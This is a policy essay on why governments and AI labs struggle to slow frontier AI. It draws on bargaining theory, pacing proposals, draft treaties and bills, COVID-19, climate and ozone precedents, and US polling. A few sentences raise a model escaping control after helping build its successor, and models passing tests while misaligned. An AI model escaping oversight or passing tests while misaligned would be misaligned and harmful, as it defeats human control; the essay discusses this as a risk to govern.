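| Pacers | Pacing | Ban | Status quo |
| Banners | Ban | Status quo | Pacing |
| Racers | Status quo | Pacing | Ban |

The Pacers would accept a ban rather than leave the race uncontrolled. The Banners think a weak law would use up the political will for a strong one, so they would rather pass nothing and try again. The Racers are afraid of AI, but they are more afraid of losing to China.

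Pacing beats a ban by two to one, because the Pacers and Racers prefer it. A ban beats the status quo with the votes of the Pacers and Banners. But the status quo beats pacing, because the Banners and Racers prefer it. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher, described cycles like this in the 18th century.

The result depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the legislature first chooses between pacing and a ban, then votes on whether to adopt the winner. Pacing wins the first vote and loses the second, so nothing passes, even though two-thirds of the members prefer a ban to nothing.

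The Pacers could prevent this by voting for the ban at the start, but to see why they should, they would have to know that the Banners would reject pacing in the final vote. The Racers would also have a reason to promise the Pacers that they will support pacing and then break the promise. Knowing how the others rank the remedies would therefore help the Pacers more than knowing that they are worried.

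### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

Caring about the future makes it easier for rivals to keep an agreement, but *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) showed that it can also make them bargain harder over the terms.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals and then have to keep the one they choose. Both states would rather have either deal than none, but each prefers a different one, so each can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. A state loses by holding out, but if it gives in, it has to live with the deal it likes less for as long as the agreement lasts.

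Either deal is worth 1 a year to the two states together. Let d be the extra share a state gets each year from its favourite, c₁ and c₂ the yearly costs to each state of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If both deals can be enforced and neither state gives in at once, the expected delay is

d / (r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − d)).

If d is 0.4, both costs are 0.5 and r is 10 percent a year, the expected delay is 2.5 years. If the states care more about the future, so that r is 5 percent, the expected delay is five years.

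Recognising a danger helps in this model because it makes going without an agreement more costly. If both costs rise to 2 and r is 10 percent, the delay falls to about ten months. That may still be too long if Amodei was right to fear a far more destructive swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months.

Fearon also noted that states have no reason to bargain seriously over a deal they don't expect anyone to keep, since either side could accept the other's terms and then ignore them. Better ways to verify an AI treaty might therefore lead states to start bargaining seriously over its terms. Those terms would matter much more in a treaty meant to last for decades than in a six-month pause.

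### What people who accept the danger propose

Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if that time is spent on alignment. He envisaged increasingly ambitious international agreements, from narrow bans and joint testing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

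His second essay, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for American law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
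- Every frontier lab would give independent evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- Labs could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models until it had gone through a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.
- The pace of development would depend on safety, so models could not pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved too.

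Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are enormous and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policies, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported the first three principles but wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

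Lifland also estimated how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. The company's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued. These forecasts from the group's own model are uncertain, but they suggest that a lab can give up a lot by delaying and still gain the world little time.

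One agreement the group would like to see is a draft treaty it calls Plan S. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and required approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

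The treaty would also restrict research, because better methods let people train an equally capable model with less computing. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, few enough that anyone could train it without approval. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the treaty would delay the benefits of AI, give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

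On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who broke it. Their bill would also pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported. Another problem is that the bill's definition might include models already on sale. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers AI that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

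Demis Hassabis had suggested a milder remedy in July: an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator, which operates under government supervision. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body would check frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Hassabis thought testing had to adapt quickly as AI changed, and that the body would need industry money to hire experts and pay for computing.

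### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the argument is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly and that, with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the research. Scher and colleagues want the option of taking decades, because nobody knows how hard the problem is and the first AIs that do research may be misaligned.

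How long alignment takes matters because the United States can slow down alone without falling behind China only for as long as its lead lasts. Scher and colleagues put that lead at around six months in 2025, and some estimates in late 2026 put it at 90 days. Both are shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, so his plan also needs China to slow down, willingly or not. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's second essay supported three bills aimed at restraining China. If alignment takes many years, no plausible American lead is long enough, and an agreement with China becomes essential.

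An American slowdown might also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, pointed out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If Chinese labs were six months behind when the United States stopped, and progressed at half their usual speed without new American models to copy, they would need a year to catch up.

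This is one reason the AI Futures Project now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules, although its earlier plan put international coordination first. Lifland and colleagues argued that the American government could order a pause today with almost no preparation, for example by making labs use all their computing power to serve customers. But if the United States paused first, it would give up something it could have offered in return for Chinese restraint. Scher and colleagues suggested a gradual approach that starts with transparency and measures to build trust.

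The plans would also give power to different people:

| Plan | Who would control the pace | A reason to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Labs, watched by evaluators and a federal agency | The labs know more than the people checking them |
| AI Futures Project | The US government, then the parties to a deal with China | Officials could misuse their power or be incompetent |
| Plan S | A council that starts with the United States and China | Two governments would track chips and researchers |
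| Sanders and Casar's ban | A new federal department | One administration could change how strictly it enforces the ban |
| Hassabis's standards body | Experts funded by industry, under US government oversight | The companies could shape the rules they have to follow |

Sanders objects to the present arrangement because it leaves the future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Scher and colleagues argued similarly when answering the charge that their treaty would encourage authoritarianism. They admitted that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but thought the greater danger was one to ten people ending up in control of a superintelligent AI.

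The Chinese-language news report *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026) cited two analysts who criticized Hassabis's plan. One said that companies have to put shareholders first and so cannot regulate themselves. The other thought that a body led by the American government and focused on national security would make other countries suspicious. A supporter answered that the nuclear industry had set up a successful system of peer review after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

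### Anthropic's leaked bill

A dispute in October showed how people who fear the same danger can disagree about a bill. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

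Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and reported any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Safety advocates called the draft weaker than Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. They objected that evaluators would not need a licence, that the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

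The word "imminent" matters a great deal if the danger is misalignment. A model might have a small chance of escaping control months later, after helping build its successor. The expected harm could be enormous, but a court might not call it imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. Someone who believes this should prefer no law to Anthropic's, just as the Banners prefer the status quo to pacing.

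Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its existing proposals as a bill. The draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people who circulate a bill are understood to be asking for what is in it. Legislators may treat a modest draft as the starting point for negotiations and bargain it down further.

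Amodei's November principles were stricter on several of the disputed points. He called for licensed testers, a broader government power to block models through an administrative process, and a federal law that would mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further. Anthropic may have changed its position in response to the criticism, or it may already have been willing to accept more than its draft asked for. Either way, critics who shared the company's fears had good reason to argue over the details.

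### Facts, interests and values

Better evidence could narrow some of these disagreements. Researchers can measure how far behind Chinese models are, and an American slowdown would show how much Chinese labs depend on copying. Governments can make China an offer to find out whether it will negotiate. Amodei has said he would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and Lifland has said he would end the pause if China refused a deal.

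How long alignment will take is also a question of fact, but people may not learn the answer soon enough, because a model can pass its tests without being aligned. Solution aversion may lead people who dislike the idea of a long halt to believe that alignment will be quick.

Evidence cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agreed that racing to build advanced AI carried a 10 percent chance of human extinction, that a 20-year pause would cut it to 1 percent, and that advanced AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year. The pause would allow 600 million deaths that AI would have prevented, but the lower risk of extinction would save, on average, 720 million of today's 8 billion people. If the pause had to last 25 years, it would allow 750 million deaths. Someone who counted only these deaths would then prefer to race, while someone who also cared about all the people who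 might live in future centuries would still choose the pause.

These invented numbers illustrate a real conflict. Amodei wrote in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Neither view rests on a mistake that an experiment could correct.

Whatever the evidence about alignment showed, a leading lab would still have an interest in rules that preserve its lead. Sanders would probably still object to a few companies controlling superintelligence even if researchers proved that it was aligned. But people can bargain over interests. Fearon pointed out that real negotiators can usually divide an issue in many more ways than his model allows, so, for example, a country that accepted slower progress could receive a share of the benefits from existing AI.

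Legislators could also put off the choice between pacing and a ban, and pass the measures that several factions support. Amodei and Lifland already agree on risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Those measures would give governments better information and some power to block dangerous models, but would not settle how fast AI should advance or when a pause should end.

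## What do climate change and COVID-19 show about recognised dangers?

People are still arguing over remedies for AI risk, and many of them, including the US president, doubt that there is much danger. Nearly every government came to accept that COVID-19 and climate change were real dangers, so these two cases can show what holds back action once a danger is recognised. COVID-19 also had an official alarm, which AI lacks.

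### The alarm of January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", the highest level of alert that international health law allows. Its director-general did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The committee advising the WHO thought countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing.

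Most governments did little for weeks. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by two former heads of government, called February 2020 "a lost month" in its report *COVID-19* (2021). Many countries took concerted action only in March, when the virus was spreading at home or their hospitals were filling up. By 11 March, when the WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases. If cases double every five days, a government that waits 30 days has 64 times as many to deal with.

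Every government heard the WHO's declaration and knew that the others had heard it too, but many did not understand it, just as few Canadians recognised the pattern of beeps. The Independent Panel noted that few seemed to realise the WHO had no higher level of alarm, and that people increasingly called for it to use the word "pandemic", a term that does not appear in the International Health Regulations.

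The timing of governments' response to COVID-19 does not show whether the word "pandemic" or the growing number of patients in hospitals prompted it, because both came at the same time. A defender of the common-knowledge claim could argue that everyone understood the word and that governments acted once they heard it.

The Panel gave two reasons for the lost month. Governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while they were unsure how bad it would be, waiting seemed less burdensome than acting. Neither reason concerns what governments thought about one another. The Panel did not give fear of looking foolish as a reason, though a health minister may well have worried about closing schools over an outbreak that then died out.

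A minority of governments acted early, some before they had a confirmed case. The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam had tried aggressively to contain the virus. Several Asian countries had set up central health agencies and clear chains of command after going through the SARS epidemic of 2003. They received the same warning as other countries, but they understood it better and had already decided who would do what.

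These governments did not need to know whether others were alarmed, because tracing infected people protects a country's own population whatever its neighbours do. This is some evidence against the weak version of the common-knowledge claim, though it comes from a case where acting alone was worthwhile.

Some leaders had the information and rejected it. The Panel found that governments in the countries with the worst results had denied the possible impact of the virus and dismissed scientific evidence. It did not name these leaders, which Lawrence Gostin, an expert on health law at Georgetown University, considered a weakness of the report (Cyprus Mail, 2021). The Panel's general explanation may therefore understate how much some governments were to blame.

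### When nobody doubted the danger

By April 2020 hardly any government doubted that the virus was dangerous, and 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies and medicines. Each restriction made sense to the government that imposed it, but it left other countries with fewer masks and a reason to keep their own. This was a security dilemma of the kind Jervis described. Even a government that was happy to keep trading if everyone else did had a reason to restrict exports before its suppliers did.

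Vaccines caused a similar conflict. By the spring of 2021, several rich countries had secured enough doses to cover their populations twice over. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of that year, but by mid-March it had shipped only 30 million. The WHO had also set up a pool in which companies and governments could share patents and know-how. Forty-one countries supported it in principle, but a year later nobody had contributed anything.

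According to the Panel, governments accepted that vaccinating only their own people would not end the pandemic, so they broadly agreed on what to do as well as on the danger. But a government that gave doses away made its own voters wait longer for protection, and it could not be sure that other governments would give doses away too.

In February 2020 most governments had failed to recognise the danger, whereas in 2021 they recognised it but failed to coordinate on sharing vaccines. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether a government that fully understood the situation would have wanted to act alone. In February 2020 it would have, because testing and contact tracing would have saved its own citizens' lives. In 2021 it usually wouldn't have wanted to give away vaccines it needed at home. A clearer alarm could have helped with the first failure, but it would have done little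 for the second and might have made the scramble for vaccines worse.

Vaccine funding and development went better. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a nonprofit founded in 2017 to pay for research on epidemic diseases, began backing COVID-19 vaccines on 20 January 2020, ten days before the WHO's declaration, when there were fewer than 600 known cases in the world. In April, experts still thought a vaccine was at least 12 to 18 months away, but by July many candidates were in advanced trials. The coalition's early funding supports Grace's point that an institution can decide in advance how to respond to a danger, so it doesn't have to wait for everyone else to become worried.

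Vaccine developers also had no reason to hold back, because each gained by finishing first and their speed helped the rest of the world. If Yudkowsky is right about AI, the danger comes from a developer finishing first.

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, governments shut schools and large parts of their economies, which shows that they will accept severe disruption when they think a danger is serious enough. But they could see people dying, they expected thousands more deaths within weeks, and each country's lockdown mainly protected its own residents. Even then, lockdowns depended on people being able to afford to stay home. The Panel cited an analysis of more than 80 countries in which restrictions on movement did not reduce COVID-19 cases in places where many people worked informally.

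### Three decades of climate treaties

Climate change has been a recognised danger for much longer, and few dangers have come closer to being common knowledge among the people in charge. Nearly every country has joined the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming since pre-industrial times well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. Ordinary people may underestimate how many others want climate policies, but governments negotiate about the problem every year and have signed the same texts.

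Emissions kept rising all the same. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report, greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. In 2025 they were 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024 and more than 50 percent higher than in 1990.

The UN now considers it impossible to keep global warming from passing 1.5°C. To limit the peak to between 1.7 and 1.8°C and then bring temperatures back down, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. If they kept all their current pledges, they would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. The world would then warm by 2.6°C this century, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026). The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected 2.3 to 2.5°C. The outlook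 has worsened partly because the United States has left the Paris Agreement and partly because researchers have revised their estimates of past emissions.

This record is strong evidence against the idea that leaders will deal with a danger once they all openly recognise it, but weaker evidence that recognition achieves nothing. Emissions have grown more slowly since Paris, and solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but another 124 increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Nobody knows how high emissions would be without the treaties.

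### Free riders abroad and losers at home

The usual explanation for this failure is free-riding, in which each country leaves the others to pay for a public good. Governments appear to think this way. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that a government's climate policy depends much more on conflict within the country than on what other countries do. Climate policy creates winners and losers at home, and the government's choice depends on which of them has more power.

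Suppose that closing a country's coal plants would give each of its 60 million people cleaner air worth €50 a year, and would cost 100,000 owners and workers €10,000 a year each. The country would gain €3 billion and lose €1 billion, so it should close the plants even if no other country does anything about the climate. But few people will campaign for €50, while most of those who stand to lose €10,000 will fight hard to keep it. The government would do better to compensate the coal industry than to seek a treaty with penalties, which is a remedy for free-riding and is unnecessary here.

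American policy fits this account fairly well. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each move followed a change of president, and neither China nor India changed its approach to emissions so abruptly. The two explanations can also work together, because an industry that opposes a carbon tax for its own reasons can tell voters that foreigners will take advantage of them.

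The difference matters for AI because people often treat the AI race as a problem between labs or between countries. Even if China offered to stop, American investors who had paid for data centres and employees with shares in the labs would still lose money from an agreement. They could oppose it even if they believed that the danger was real and that China was sincere.

### Knowing where the danger begins

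Countries could find it easier to cooperate against a disaster that strikes at a definite threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that China and the United States would be in a stag hunt if both had to cut emissions to avoid crossing such a threshold. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argued that the threat of disaster would then enforce an agreement to cut emissions, since any country that broke it would bring the disaster on itself.

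In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested what happens when nobody knows exactly where the tipping point is. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips that stood for cuts in emissions, and another €20 that they could not spend. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to prevent disaster, each member lost €15.

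Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. The others knew only that a computer would pick the number at the end from a range in which every value was equally likely. Before buying, each student proposed how much the group should contribute and pledged an amount of their own, but the pledges were not binding.

| Chips needed | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
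|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 percent |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of the 30 groups had any chance of escaping, and its chance was 7 percent.

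Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted that cooperation would collapse between the second and third rows. An expensive chip cost €1 and returned €0.05 to the buyer, so its net cost was €0.95. If the group had bought enough chips to be inside a range of width R, one more chip lowered the chance of disaster by 1/R. That saved the buyer an average of €15/R. The chip was therefore worth buying for selfish reasons only if

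15/R > 0.95,

which means that R had to be less than about 15.8. In the 145 to 155 version, R was 10 and the chip saved €1.50. In the 140 to 160 version, R was 20 and it saved only €0.75, so each student did better to leave the last chips to someone else. The game had turned from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The students in the third row all knew that disaster was coming, what it would cost them and how to prevent it, but they still failed to prevent it. They had read the same instructions, answered questions to show they understood them and played five practice rounds. If everyone had bought 16 chips, the group would have been safe and each member would have finished with €32. If nobody had bought any, each would have finished with €16.

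Groups in this experiment cooperated reliably only when it was common knowledge where the danger began, not just that it existed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be seems to matter much less. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, found that groups still cooperated when they didn't know the size of the loss.

Researchers might hope to solve this problem by learning more as the danger approaches. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund finished below a threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money. At the start, most groups knew only that the threshold was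 between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

The more precise warning increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while the vaguer one had no such effect. A warning may come too late if members of a group are already used to giving little and expecting little from the others. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues point to earlier research in which people contributed more when the threshold for disaster was uncertain than when there was no threshold.

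These were games for small sums among students or members of a university community, and a single disaster hit everyone equally. Real governments can also negotiate for years and punish one another. But the pattern in climate policy looks similar. Diplomats chose the Paris targets, and nothing in nature changes suddenly at exactly 2°C. A country that pushes the world from 1.99 to 2.01°C suffers little extra harm itself, so the target cannot deter it the way the 150-chip threshold deterred the students.

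### The same problem in AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it. Even a threshold that a company sets for itself can be hard to locate, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold showed.

The uncertainty could lead a lab into disaster even if it had no rivals. Suppose the lab would lose 100 if it lost control of its models, it gains 3 from each improvement to them, and exactly one of the next R improvements will cause the disaster. If R is 20, the first improvement carries an expected loss of 100/20 = 5, so the lab stops. If R is 50, the expected loss is only 2, so the lab goes ahead. Each safe improvement leaves fewer remaining, which makes the next one riskier. A lab that weighed each improvement separately would stop after 17, when the expected loss from the next would exceed 3, but by then it would have run a 34 percent chance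 of disaster.

AI is also harder than the chip game in one respect. The students could make up for a selfish member by buying extra chips, but if any single lab can build an AI that escapes control, the other labs can't make up for it by being more careful.

Governments could agree on a limit themselves, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty, so that everyone would know what counted as breaking the agreement. But an agreed limit works only if exceeding it has bad consequences, and governments have to impose a penalty if none follows naturally.

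### How countries protected the ozone layer

Countries did impose a penalty when they set out to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The main threat was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later agreed to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty. Countries have stopped producing almost all of the chemicals it first covered, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

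Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before researchers had established the cause of the ozone hole they had reported over Antarctica in 1985. The danger was, if anything, less fully recognised then than the danger of climate change is today.

Other conditions were much better for phasing out CFCs. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. The substitutes were affordable, and most consumers never noticed the change. Rich countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the switch, so there were few losers and governments could compensate some of them.

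Barrett and Dannenberg especially credit the treaty's trade restrictions. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Suppose that staying out gains a country 2 but loses it 5 in trade if every other country has joined, and proportionally less if fewer have. The country should then join once more than 40 percent of the others have. The treaty created this threshold, which did not exist in nature. Everyone could count the members, so public knowledge of who had joined could lead more countries to join.

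### How AI compares

| Danger | Recognition | Cost of acting | Number of actors | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in February 2020 | A public alarm that many governments misjudged | Modest at first, far higher later | Nearly 200 governments, each able to protect its own people | Testing for cases, though tests were scarce | Most waited until March |
| Sharing COVID-19 supplies and vaccines | Almost complete | A longer wait for a country's own citizens | A few rich buyers and manufacturers | Counting exports and deliveries | Fast vaccines and unequal sharing |
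| Climate change | Nearly all governments, but nobody knows where the worst harm begins | High, and heaviest for fossil-fuel producers | Nearly 200 governments, though the G20 produce 76 percent of emissions | National records, satellites and measurements of the air | Slower growth, but emissions still near their record |
| Ozone loss | Widespread, though scientists were unsure of some causes | Low, because there were substitutes | A small number of producers | Records of production and trade | A near-complete phase-out |
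| Loss of control over AI | Several lab leaders, but not the US president | Very high for the labs and their investors | A few labs and two main governments | Evaluators in some labs, no international inspection | More checks, but no joint limit on speed |

AI most resembles COVID-19 in how fast the danger could grow. An official who sees how little damage the 2026 break-ins did is tempted to wait and see, as a health minister was in February 2020. But the minister could protect the country by acting alone, while a government that stops its own labs still faces whatever foreign labs build. In this respect AI is more like the struggle over vaccines, where each country feared being the only one to give something up.

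AI risk resembles climate change in that no one knows where the dangerous threshold is, and the people who would lose from a slowdown are wealthy. Still, a few labs and two governments could negotiate more easily than the nearly 200 countries in climate talks. Leaders might also take AI more seriously than climate change, because the disaster could come within years and would not spare the people who caused it. In 2020, when governments expected many deaths from COVID-19 within weeks, they made sacrifices that they have never made for the climate.

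AI resembles ozone-depleting chemicals mainly in having few producers. It has no obvious substitute that would earn the labs as much money, though existing models could provide many of the benefits if customers were content with them. A treaty could also use trade as the Montreal Protocol did, because training frontier models takes advanced chips that few companies can make. Members could sell chips to one another and refuse them to countries that did not accept limits and inspections. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but it has not offered to lift the restrictions if Chinese labs slow down, so the restrictions give China no reason to slow them down.

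## If majorities want caution on AI, why has policy lagged?

During the COVID-19 lockdowns, governments could ask for sacrifices because most voters wanted them to act. Most Americans also want their government to do more about AI, but at the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a law to control frontier models. Politicians and lab leaders can read the polls. If they all know that most people want caution, something other than ignorance of public opinion must be holding policy back.

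### What people tell pollsters

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans what they thought of the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing. Sixty-three percent said "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were not sure.

The pollster AP-NORC asked a similar question from 24 to 28 September, after the summer's break-ins and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said "too quickly".

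Other pollsters have found that anywhere from half of voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*) to 71 percent of Americans in May (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*) say AI is moving too fast. None found more than a small minority who wanted it to go faster.

In October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults, and 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

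Support for regulation is broader still. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October 2026, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that 86 percent of Democrats, 68 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of daily AI users held this view. In a Quinnipiac University poll in late September, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

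People elsewhere are often worried too, though less than Americans. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 16 percent were more excited than concerned. In Britain, 72 percent told the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

Public opinion on AI looks very different in China. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the population as a whole, and a question about products is weak evidence of how much people fear losing control of AI. Even so, if Chinese leaders ever agree to slow AI development,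 it will probably not be because of public pressure.

### Why a large majority can be weak

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may never think about it when voting. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue its salience, and the salience of AI has been low. In May 2026, 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts named AI as the most important issue for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026).

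However, AI has quickly become a higher priority for Americans. In December 2025, 7 percent put it among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in early October, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No other issue in the survey grew as much over the year. By October, about as many Americans chose AI as chose crime or taxes, but far more, 61 percent, chose the cost of living.

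Between February and September, the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed, while the share who wanted politicians to make it a priority more than doubled. The polls used different samples and wording, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the events of the summer did more to make already worried people prioritise the issue than to worry others. The election campaign and a growing dispute over data centres may also have contributed to the increase.

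Answers also depend on how pollsters ask the question. When YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, 41 percent were and 45 percent were not. That 41 percent is lower than the 53 percent who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity someday, but the two results are consistent, because a person could expect AI to destroy humanity in a thousand years and not be concerned about it. YouGov (2025) also asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. As in the surveys of AI researchers, someone could be very worried about AI and still name other dangers first.

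People will also give opinions on policies they know nothing about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third took a position on it. Few of those who want "more regulation" of AI are likely to have compared a licensing system with a waiting period for new models, yet that choice divides the people writing the bills.

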